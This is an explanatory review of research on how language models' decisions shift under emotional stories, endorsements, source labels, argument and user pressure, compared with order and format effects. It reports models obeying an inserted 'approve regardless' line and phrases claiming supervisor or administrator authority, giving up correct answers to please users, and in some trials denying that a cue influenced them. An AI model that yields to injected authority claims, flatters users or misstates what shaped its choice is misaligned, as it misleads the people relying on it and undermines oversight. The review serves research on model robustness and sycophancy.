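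In the immigration cases, which apply rules such as the filing deadline for asylum, the stories had a small but detectable effect, averaging +0.8 points. Six of the eight models didn't shift at all, even when an asylum seeker described torture, while Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points. Llama-3-8B also gave the right answer only 45.4% of the time when the evidence changed, so it was already following the rules poorly. That can't fully explain its shift, because Mistral-7B did slightly worse on the same test and barely shifted.

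Chun and Elkins infer from the base model, Qwen3 8B, that instruction tuning creates the resistance to stories, but their comparison does not establish this. The base model rarely produced a usable answer, and the 152 it did produce are too few to show whether stories move it more than they move a tuned model. The tuned models they compare it with, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, also come from other model families, so tuning is not the only difference.

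The models' decisions did change, however, when Chun and Elkins added a line telling the model to approve regardless. The approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the line, but the other seven models largely followed it. The line came before the description of the model's role, where a developer's instructions would normally go, so following it is different from being swayed by an applicant.

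### The missing formatting test

The paper's "paradox" is that models are brittle when the format of a request changes but steady when someone pleads with them. Only the finding about pleading comes from its own experiment. For the brittleness, Chun and Elkins cite work such as that of Sclar and colleagues, who used different tasks and older models, and measured the gap between the best and worst layouts. An average directed shift is much less sensitive to instability because opposite flips cancel.

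Two other papers by Elkins and Chun (2026) study wording. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* tested 16 models on 14 ethical scenarios and found that open-source models endorsed a prohibited action 77% of the time when the prompt said that someone should *not* do it. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* compared ethical judgments across logically equivalent prompts with different sentence structures. These papers change grammar rather than layout, and the ethical scenarios are more open than a lending threshold. A model could be easily swayed by both wording and stories on open questions, but by neither on loan rules.

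Clear-cut rules create wide decision margins, so any influence is unlikely to change the decision. The models Chun and Elkins tested seem to have been close to certain, since the four they class as frontier models agreed with one another on 99.7% of decisions on average. Reordering "approve" and "deny" might well have changed as little as the emotional appeals did.

Their data could partly settle this. They ran the same cases with answers in free text and in JSON, a structured data format, which is a change of task setup. But they report how much the format changed the story's influence, and the useful figure here would be the number of decisions that differ between the two formats. The format did affect whether models gave a usable answer, since 6.0% of responses failed in JSON and none failed in free text.

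A better test would apply both kinds of change to cases that could go either way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selects such cases for a study of precedents. Its case author wrote 310 borderline requests under policies such as refund rules and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one to three of four attempts. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested both order and framing on 20 models choosing between risky prospects. Reasoning models were insensitive to the order of the prospects and to whether the prompt described them as gains or losses. The study didn't test emotional pleas, but it gives no sign that order matters more than framing for those models.

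### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins describe the models as roughly 100 times more resistant to framing than people, for whom they put the effect at an h of 0.3 to 0.8. That ratio is unreliable because its denominator is indistinguishable from zero. If the true shift were −1.7 points, the edge of the 95% interval, the models' h would be about 0.036, and the low human estimate of 0.3 would be only about eight times as large.

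The human figures also come from other experiments, many of which tested gain and loss framing rather than hardship stories. Nobody gave the nine cases to people. The closest parallel is a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which judges told jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence, with effects of 0.30 to 0.45. But such evidence is often relevant to guilt, while a hardship story is irrelevant to whether 672 is below 680. Human loan officers might also refuse that mortgage almost every time.

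*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant appears and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. Prompts meant to make it act more like a human judge didn't change this. According to Posner and Saran's summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

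This is better evidence of resistance to emotional appeals than the mortgage case, because applying precedent takes more judgment than comparing two numbers. It also weakens the contrast between models and people, since law students in the same experiment behaved much as GPT-4o did. Posner doubts that this resistance is a virtue in a judge. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

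Models don't always show less bias than people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models had a weaker halo effect than people, in which one good quality influences how the rest are judged, but a stronger tendency to see victims as virtuous. In *Framing Matters* (2026), legal decisions became unstable when the narration changed but the facts did not.

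### Emotion where no rule settles the answer

Chun and Elkins limit their claim to naturally occurring emotional stories in structured tasks with explicit rules. They warn against extending it to open-ended tasks or to settings where empathy is appropriate, and they treat formatting, flattery of the user's views and deliberate attacks as separate problems. They also note that, in other research, models judged a text differently when it was attributed to a different source.

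Emotional wording has little effect on accuracy when questions have known answers. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing happiness, fear or another emotion before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. Accuracy usually changed little, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026. Accuracy differed by 0.04 percentage points between positive and negative emotional framings. Both were 1.3 to 1.4 points less accurate than neutral prompts, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A follow-up with unemotional filler suggests that any irrelevant text may distract the models.

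Results are less uniform when the model has to choose for itself. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene and then play a card game in which two of the four decks pay well at first but lose money over time. Emotion had no significant effect on average, but in some settings anger made models less sensitive to losses, and early in the game it could make them settle on a few decks too soon.

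SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a shopping experiment that found much larger effects. Three commercial models filled grocery baskets from a simulated Walmart catalogue, in some runs after reading a violent passage, such as one about a car crash or military combat. Across 2,250 runs, the violent passages made the baskets less healthy by 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations, while dull passages changed almost nothing. The effects may have been larger because a grocery basket has no single right answer, whereas a model playing the card game can learn from feedback which decks are better.

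## The case that endorsements and authority matter more

Chun and Elkins's hardship stories had no bearing on whether a credit score of 672 was below 680, and they changed almost no decisions. Endorsements may change more because they can be evidence. Someone choosing between two similar pairs of headphones has some reason to take the pair that experts recommend. The view that persuasion matters more than form rests mainly on cues like this. Its best support is two experiments from late 2026 that tested both endorsements and option order.

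### Putting a price on a sentence

Choice rates are a poor way to compare strong influences, because when two products are otherwise alike, almost any extra sentence can determine which one a model recommends. When two pairs of headphones cost the same, GPT-4o recommended the pair described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It also recommended a pair 99% of the time when the added sentence said only that each unit has a serial number printed on it.

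Buecheler and colleagues therefore measured how much extra the model would let the customer pay. They found each cue's price-equivalent in four steps:

1. They took two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added the cue to one description.
2. They asked the model which product it would recommend, 24 times for each pair of products, balancing which product had the cue and which came first.
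3. They raised the price of the product with the cue by 2%, then by larger steps up to 26%, and asked again each time.
4. They found the premium at which the model chose that product half the time, drawing a straight line between the two nearest prices they had tested.

If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue at a premium of g, then

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

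The claim about 10,000 customers had the same effect as a 12.9% difference in price on headphones, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The serial number's effect was equivalent to 2.0%. The main experiment covered seven models and 113,472 trials, and GPT-4o was tested on the full set of cues.

| What the description added | GPT-4o, headphones | GPT-4o, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 1.1% |
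| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in that kind of product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival says 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | Over 26% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A printed serial number | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Rated 4.8 out of 5 (the rival says 9.6 out of 10) | 0.0% | 0.2% |
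| Chosen by 25% of shoppers (the rival says 1 in 4) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Changing only the format of a number had no effect, but a recommendation from experts offset a price difference of about a fifth. The length of the added text explains little of this, since the claim about 10,000 customers was still worth 10.6% when the rival product carried a neutral sentence of similar length.

The largest figure is for the sentences about keeping and returning the product. It measures a framing effect, so it doesn't show that endorsements persuade. The figure also combines the appeal of the positive sentence with any harm the negative sentence does to the rival product, whereas the expert recommendation competed against a description with no added sentence.

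Buecheler and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o responds to any mention of experts. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9% of the price, hardly more than the serial number, while a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%. At equal prices, the typed decision model Jev rejected the coffee machine recommended by audio experts in all 144 trials. Both models therefore seem to treat an expert's opinion as information about the product, as a sensible shopper would. But a fifth of the price is a lot to pay for a sentence that the seller supplies and that names no expert. The researchers didn't give people the same task, so it is unclear whether human shoppers would pay less.

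### The price of coming first

The same method can measure the effect of position as a price difference. The researchers showed each model two identical products with no cue and raised the price of the first one until the model chose it only half the time.

| Model | First position | Expert recommendation | Number one best-seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 14.0% | 15.1% |
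| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | Over 80% | 1.9% | Over 110% |

For the first four models, which respond clearly to price, first position was worth at most 3.2%, while the best-seller claim was worth 8% to 21%. This is the strongest evidence that endorsements outweigh position, but the pattern doesn't hold for every cue or model. For Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation was worth little more than first position, and the margins of error overlap. For GPT-4o mini, it was worth less than first position.

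Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon, shows a limit of the method. If δ is the pull of a cue and λ is the model's sensitivity to price, then in a simple model of choice

price-equivalent = δ/λ

When a model's choices barely depend on price, its λ is close to zero, so even a weak effect has a very large price-equivalent. Nova Micro's figures of over 80% and over 110% mostly reflect its low sensitivity to price, so they don't establish that it is more easily influenced than GPT-4o.

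Sensitivity to price also changes within one model, so the table's gap between first position (1.0%) and an expert recommendation (19.8%) for GPT-4o is misleading. GPT-4o stopped choosing the expert-recommended headphones at a price premium of 25.7% when they were listed first, but at 13.1% when they were listed second. Swapping the order counts the advantage of first position twice, because the recommended product loses it and the rival gains it. First position was therefore worth about 6% in this test, half the difference of 12.6 points. This is probably higher than the table's figure because a strong cue makes GPT-4o less sensitive to price. With the claim about 10,000 customers, its measured response to each extra percentage point of price was only about a quarter as steep as with no cue. By this estimate, the expert recommendation has about three times the effect of first position, compared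 with twenty times in the table.

Form had a larger effect on the strength of endorsements in Jev. Jev still preferred the product with the number one best-seller claim at a premium of 26% when that product came first, but the advantage disappeared at 4.2% when it came second. In an earlier run, the researchers gave Jev the same product descriptions as structured data instead of a chat prompt, and the claim about 10,000 customers was worth 10.8% on headphones, compared with 2.0% in the chat prompt.

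These results come from six pairs of products in each of two categories of consumer electronics. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to over 26% between pairs of headphones, and rewording the request changed the price-equivalents of the strongest cues by several points. The models are also well behind the best available in December 2026. The ranking of the cues is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. The researchers priced only two formal features, position and the format of numbers, so the study doesn't show how much a table or bold type is worth. Sellers trying to manipulate product rankings can write endorsements but usually can't choose the order in which products are listed.

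### Reader votes and typed decision models

Agrawal and Mamidi collected 702,000 judgements from Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. In the choice tasks, each model picked the funnier of two short texts, the more helpful of two responses or the better of two summaries. To test the effect of endorsements, they placed a note above one text stating that 80% of previous readers had preferred it and a note above the other stating 20%, then swapped the notes.

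They measured the effect of position the same way, comparing a text's probability when it came first with its probability when it came second, so the endorsement and position figures are directly comparable. The table gives the size of each shift in probability, ignoring direction, and the flip rates for two of the changes.

| Task and model | Endorsement, points | Position, points | Label A or B, points | Flips when endorsements swap | Flips when asked for the worse text |
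|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, Jev | 13.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 22.0% | 12.7% |
| Humour, Clef | 4.8 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 10.1% | 28.5% |
| Humour, Perplexity | 27.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 40.4% | 9.2% |
| Helpfulness, Jev | 13.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 18.3% | 13.5% |
| Helpfulness, Clef | 4.4 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.7% | 67.7% |
| Helpfulness, Perplexity | 19.1 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 27.1% | 9.2% |
| Summaries, Jev | 12.7 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 16.2% | 17.9% |
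| Summaries, Clef | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 12.5% | 45.6% |
| Summaries, Perplexity | 22.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 34.2% | 11.4% |

The endorsement had a larger effect than position in all nine rows and always favoured the endorsed text. Position favoured the first text in some rows and the second in others. Chance can't explain the flips, since at most 3.2% of choices changed when a model received the same request again.

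Clef is an exception to the claim that endorsements outweigh form. On all three tasks, labelling a text A rather than B shifted Clef's probabilities more than the votes did, although the difference on helpfulness is small. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 flipped 11% to 17% of Clef's choices, also more than swapping the endorsements did on each task.

Asking which text was *worse* also had a large effect on Clef. A consistent model would name the text it had rejected before, but Clef chose the same response as both more and less helpful in 67.7% of pairs. Its agreement with human preferences on summaries fell by 23 points to 51%, about chance. This change of task setup had a higher flip rate than the endorsement in four of the nine rows. But this failure differs from sensitivity to layout, because the question has changed and Clef often answers as if it hadn't.

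When the models rated single texts instead of choosing between two, favourable reader feedback raised the ratings in every case, by 3 to 21 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the number of levels on the rating scale, along with their descriptions, moved average ratings by up to 8 points. In four of the nine combinations of model and task, this changed ratings more than the feedback did. But a new scale tends to move all the ratings together and largely preserves their order, while an endorsement can lift one text above another.

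The effect also depended on the kind of endorsement. A note that a previous automated evaluator had selected a text shifted choices by 5 points at most. A bare command to choose one option usually had a small effect too, but it raised that option's probability by 10 points when Perplexity judged summaries and the command was on the second text.

Reader votes are reasonable evidence of which joke people find funnier, because they measure that almost directly. But the instructions told the models to judge only the text, and the researchers had invented the votes and given the 80% to each text in turn, so following them could not improve the judgements overall. Accuracy still fell less than the flip rates might suggest. Perplexity's agreement with people on humour fell by 4.6 or 6.0 points, depending on which text had the favourable vote, compared with a version that left the feedback unspecified.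 Most of the other changes were small or uncertain.

### Labels that name the source

Agrawal and Mamidi found the largest shift when they labeled one summary as human-written and the other as AI-written, which moved Clef's probabilities by 32 points toward the human label. Swapping the two labels flipped 39.5% of its choices. On helpfulness, the same labels had no detectable effect on Clef.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran an earlier and larger test of source labels and found that the effect depends heavily on the subject. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once with no source named and nine times with different sources, giving 192,000 ratings. Average agreement was above 90% with no source named.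 Attributing the statements to "a person" or to a language model changed average agreement by less than one point.

Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with them by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international relations, where Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and that of OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.6. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the stated author was American.

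Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a statement by the views they expect its supposed author to hold. If so, the label works differently from an endorsement. It seems to make the models assess whether the statement is typical of its author rather than whether it is right, and being atypical is a poor reason to disagree with a statement. The results are good evidence that information about a source can change a judgement, but weaker evidence that models defer to authority. The study also didn't vary layout or order, so it can't show whether these affect judgements more or less than source labels do.

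### Short phrases before an instruction

In the shopping and reader-vote experiments, an endorsement might be evidence of an option's quality. Geng and colleagues instead used phrases unrelated to the content of the task. They tested five open-weight models on 50 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions. One pair, for example, asked for a paragraph arguing only that remote work raises productivity and another arguing only that it lowers productivity. They placed either one of 400 social phrases, averaging eight words, or meaningless filler text before the second instruction.

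| Text before the second instruction | Followed only the second | Followed only the first | Attempted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 9.0% | 87.2% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.3% | 30.3% | 42.3% |
| Social phrase | 46.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% |

The filler accounts for about half of the rise from 3.8% to 46.9%. However, it increased compliance with the first instruction almost as much as with the second, so its average directed shift was close to zero. The models differed widely. After the filler, the two Qwen models followed only the second instruction in 42% of cases and only the first in 13% and 18%, while Mistral-7B followed only the first in 58%. Meaningless text can therefore change a model's behavior substantially, but the direction depends on the model. The social phrases increased compliance with the second instruction in all five models, by 12 to 28 points more than the filler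 did.

Some phrases worked much better than others, and the ranking was similar in all five models. On average, they followed only the second instruction in 63% of cases after a reminder of past favours, such as the user's patience, 62% after a claim to be a supervisor or system administrator, 52% after a plea of distress or urgency, and 45% after a claim that a senior person had approved the request. Emotional pleas can therefore influence a model when no rule settles the matter.

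Social proof reached only 26%, the same as the meaningless filler, although it was among the strongest cues in the shopping experiment. The difference makes sense if models respond to what a claim implies. If 100,000 people bought a product, that is some reason to think it is good, but if most AI assistants can do a task, that is no reason to do it instead of another. This explanation fits less well with the fact that reminders about past favours worked, because the user's patience is no better a reason to prefer one instruction.

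Some of the influence that Geng and colleagues measure is correct behaviour. A user who writes "Make this the sole focus right now" is telling the model which of the two instructions they want, so it should follow that one. A claim of urgency may also be a fair sign of what matters most to the user.

### One sentence in a moral choice

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasion cues changed the balance of verdicts by at most about 4 points. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on simpler choices. They presented each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the same cue favouring the other. The cues included a user's stated preference, a survey result, an emotional appeal and a claim about what a thoughtful AI assistant would do. They tested models from five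 families, with and without reasoning.

In the first set of choices, the model decided which of two groups of people to save from death. The second set used BBQ questions without the "can't answer" option, and the third used everyday dilemmas between two values. The cues shifted choice rates by an average of 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 percentage points respectively, while rerunning the original prompts changed them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In one extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time on a set of BBQ questions. Adding a sentence about which group a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

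Shifts of this size probably occurred partly because the models had little other information. A Reddit post gives many details about a conflict, while these prompts often gave only the groups and their sizes, and the models couldn't abstain. The researchers also counterbalanced the order of the groups, so the study gives no estimate of the effect of position to compare with the effect of the cues.

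Many cues also moved the models away from the option the cue favoured. This was true of 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the life-saving choices and 10.5% in BBQ, compared with 0.2% in the everyday dilemmas. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for much of this, as about three quarters of its significant effects on the first two sets went against the cue. Cues based on surveys and hearsay backfired most often.

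A cue can have a large effect without helping the side it supports. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often saw the cue as pressure to discriminate and overcorrected. In 78% of the sampled backfire trials, when the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had tried to influence the decision, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice.

In the life-saving choices, reasoning reduced the effects of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%, and in BBQ it reduced them slightly. But it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples that all favoured the same group. In their reasoning, the models treated these examples as clues to a hidden rule, which is often sensible because users commonly give examples to show what they want.

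A small pilot with GPT-5.2 shows how hard it can be to say when a model should follow an authority. The model had to choose which of two groups of emergency patients to treat first. Without a cue, it chose patients arriving by private ambulance from a residential community 53% of the time and patients arriving on foot from a bus station 47% of the time. When the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance patients first, the model chose them only 12% of the time. When the chief preferred the patients from the bus station, it chose them 81% of the time. Hospital staff would normally have good reason to follow the chief, who may know something they don't, but they would also have good reason to object if the preference seemed to depend on wealth. The model could not tell from the prompt which was the case.

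## How far arguments and repeated pressure move models

Studies of sustained persuasion test models more fully than one-sentence cues do. A sentence saying that the chief of emergency medicine prefers one group of patients gives a model almost nothing to assess, while an argument gives it reasons, and a user who keeps pressing can make several arguments. Many of these studies also use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell whether a model that changed its answer corrected a mistake or made one.

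### Several rounds of persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful. They then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message they asked the question again, but left this check out of the conversation so it could not influence later rounds. The table gives the share of questions on which the messages failed to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

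| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, made 82.5% of its changes right after the first message. Size doesn't explain the whole ranking, since the smaller Qwen model was more resistant on average than a model ten times its size.

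No strategy worked on every model. Telling GPT-4o mini in its system message that it had low self-esteem lowered its resistance by 19 points on average, although this adds no argument. Presenting the persuader as an authority made Mistral 7B more resistant, and polite wording did the same for Llama 3.2-3B.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, also tested corrections. Using a method called DuET-PD, they first asked a model a multiple-choice question, then sent it three messages arguing for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test. Every message claimed that a particular answer was correct, and all but the simplest version added an appeal.

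| What the messages contained | Closed models: right answers abandoned | Closed models: wrong answers corrected | Open models: right answers abandoned | Open models: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion only | 32.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Assertion and evidence | 40.9% | 85.8% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| Assertion and authority | 40.2% | 84.2% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Assertion and hopeful emotion | 34.1% | 79.6% | 65.8% | 79.5% |
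| Assertion and fear or guilt | 34.7% | 80.9% | 65.9% | 81.2% |

The bare assertion accounted for most of the changes in answers. Adding evidence made the two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, somewhat more likely to change their answers, while adding emotional appeals had little effect on them. In the seven open models, emotional appeals changed answers less often than the assertion alone.

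Evidence also helped the misleading messages about as much as the corrections (8.7 and 7.7 points, respectively). GPT-4o mini had drafted the appeals for both sides, and a model that can't look anything up can't easily distinguish an invented statistic from a real one.

### Advocates before a model judge

Hard legal questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't count corrections. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) instead separated the skill of the advocate from the merits of the case. They used 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model configurations then judged the cases. Each read the facts and one argument per side, and the two arguments always came from different advocates.

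Each advocate argued randomly chosen sides, so the merits should favour none of them. A judge that ignores the arguments should find for each advocate about half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of the n cases in which they meet, then

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won about 58% to 70% of cases. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of cases. Chance inflates the lowest scores a little. With about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that ignored the arguments would score around 0.04, because the formula counts a difference in either direction as positive.

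A low score doesn't always mean independent judgement. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed 58% of its rulings when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It probably failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

Reversing the order changed 11% to 58% of rulings, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis conclude that this goes well beyond random variation for almost every model, but their figures don't support that for the steadiest ones. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a large reasoning budget gave its usual ruling 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree up to 15% of the time, which is more than the 11% of rulings that changed with the order. Order probably did matter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the same calculation gives at most 6% and reversing the order changed 18% of its rulings.

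Position could change many individual rulings, but a better advocate was a more reliable way to win. The directed shift from position, measured as the first party's win rate relative to an even split, was less than 10 points in 19 of the 20 configurations and 15 points in the other. For every judge, the most unequal pair of advocates moved that win rate further.

The researchers also tested whether judges were responding to legal content or to rhetorical form, meaning an argument's fluency and logical structure rather than its layout. They gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' points, which should have helped the weaker advocates catch up if content were decisive. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. When an advocate argued against a copy of itself that lacked the summary, the version with the summary won more often in all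 eight match-ups, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32. Legal content therefore helps, but supplying it removed little of the stronger advocates' advantage.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so their ratings can't establish whether the models were rewarding good arguments.

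### The same argument in a different conversation

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) presented models with the same argument at different places in a conversation. It used multiple-choice questions on which two models had reasoned their way to different answers. In one version, a user replied to the first model's answer with the other model's full reasoning. In the other, the first model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one.

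Overall, eight models chose the opposing answer 56% of the time when it came as a user's reply and 44% of the time when the two answers appeared side by side. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 65% and 41% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini was the exception, choosing it less often when it came from a user (38%) than when the answers appeared side by side (46%).

Short, casual replies could succeed more often than full reasoning. "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a formal request to assess the bare answer C. These two prompts differed in more than tone, since the formal request included a direction to take the model's earlier analysis into account, and the casual reply could be read as an instruction.

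Suttle and Lillis found that presenting an argument in a conversation can make a model either more or less likely to change its answer. They gave each model acting as a judge a one-sided argument against the ruling it had reached on the facts alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% of trials when it saw the argument in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when the argument followed its own earlier ruling in a conversation. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the rate fell from 74% in a fresh prompt to 46% in a conversation. Some models seem to stick to an earlier answer when they can see it, while others give way to the user who objects to it.

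Telling a model whose opinion it is reading can also change its answer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models a position on a moral dilemma that they had not favoured, and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred that position in 91% of trials when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In a smaller test, GPT-4o preferred the position 81% of the time when a note called it "your previous answer", and 13% when "your" was removed. The word "your" makes a false claim about the model's own history, so this isn't sensitivity to surface formatting. Newer models were less affected, and GPT-5.4's rate differed by only 5 points between positions attributed to itself and to another AI.

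Requiring a confidence score is a clearer change of task setup. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement, resistance to the misleading messages fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. They had expected stating confidence to make models firmer, as it can in people. Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on hate speech dropped from 61% to 5%, while Mistral 7B's on general knowledge rose from 9% to 45%. In both cases, adding a confidence score changed resistance more than any change of persuasion strategy did.

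### User pressure compared with order and labels

Huang and Zhang (2026) make the most direct comparison on current models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of its own judgement. They asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether the conduct described in each of 240 short accounts was morally wrong or acceptable. They then replayed each conversation with and without an added line from the user, and took the difference as the effect of that line. They also varied the order and labels of the answers, so the same experiment measures those effects too.

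Across ten models, how far a user's opinion moved a model had almost no correlation with how far an objection did. When a user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5, but the objection "I don't think your answer is right" shifted each of them by less than 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved more after the objection (21.7 and 15.2 points) than after the opinion (13.1 and 2.9).

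Order and labels usually had smaller effects. Swapping the letters attached to the verdicts had no detectable effect, and listing a verdict first in the original question raised its share by 2.1 points. The order in the follow-up had a detectable effect in 20 of 90 comparisons, mostly in GPT-5 mini. When that model restated its verdict in its own words, it favored the first-listed verdict by 15.8 points. This effect was larger than that of the user's objection but less than half that of the user's opinion. When the model answered yes or no, it favored the last-listed option by 23.3 points.

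Most of the accounts were easy for the models, so order could have little effect on their answers. Easy accounts also limited the effect of user pressure, which was much larger on close calls. But for the most affected models, about half of the total effect of user pressure still came from accounts on which every initial answer had agreed. A wide decision margin therefore only partly protects a model's answer from a user's opinion.

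Claude Haiku 4.5's shift after the objection fell from 21.7 points to 4.2 when the model had to answer yes or no. The order and labels within that format usually mattered little, but the experiment doesn't show that formatting in general has little effect, because the required answer format changed how large an effect of pressure the researchers could detect.

GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays. It was far steadier than the older models that gave way to repeated messages, but it faced only a single line from a user, which is a milder test than several rounds of argument.

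### When a model ought to change its answer

Holding an answer under pressure is a fault when the user is right, because a model that never yields can't be corrected. A high flip rate may therefore reflect either gullibility or a willingness to fix mistakes. To tell which, researchers have to compare how the model responds to good and bad arguments.

On the knowledge questions in DuET-PD, GPT-4o accepted 85.3% of corrections and abandoned 51.1% of its right answers when given misleading messages. Llama 3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of corrections but abandoned 96.7% of its right answers. GPT-4o was therefore much more selective about when it yielded, although Tan and colleagues treat its lower acceptance of corrections as a sign of stubbornness. Part of its advantage may come from how strongly it favored its initial answers, since the corrections targeted questions it got wrong, the misleading messages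 targeted questions it got right, and a model is probably less sure of its wrong answers.

On safety questions, Llama 3.1-8B was misled 94.2% of the time and corrected 71.7% of the time. GPT-4o abandoned only 12.5% of its right answers, but it accepted 26.3% of corrections.

Huang and Zhang asked six models to follow two counters through many steps of arithmetic and say whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 yielded selectively, often redoing the calculation under pressure. Under four of the six civil challenges, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any working. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

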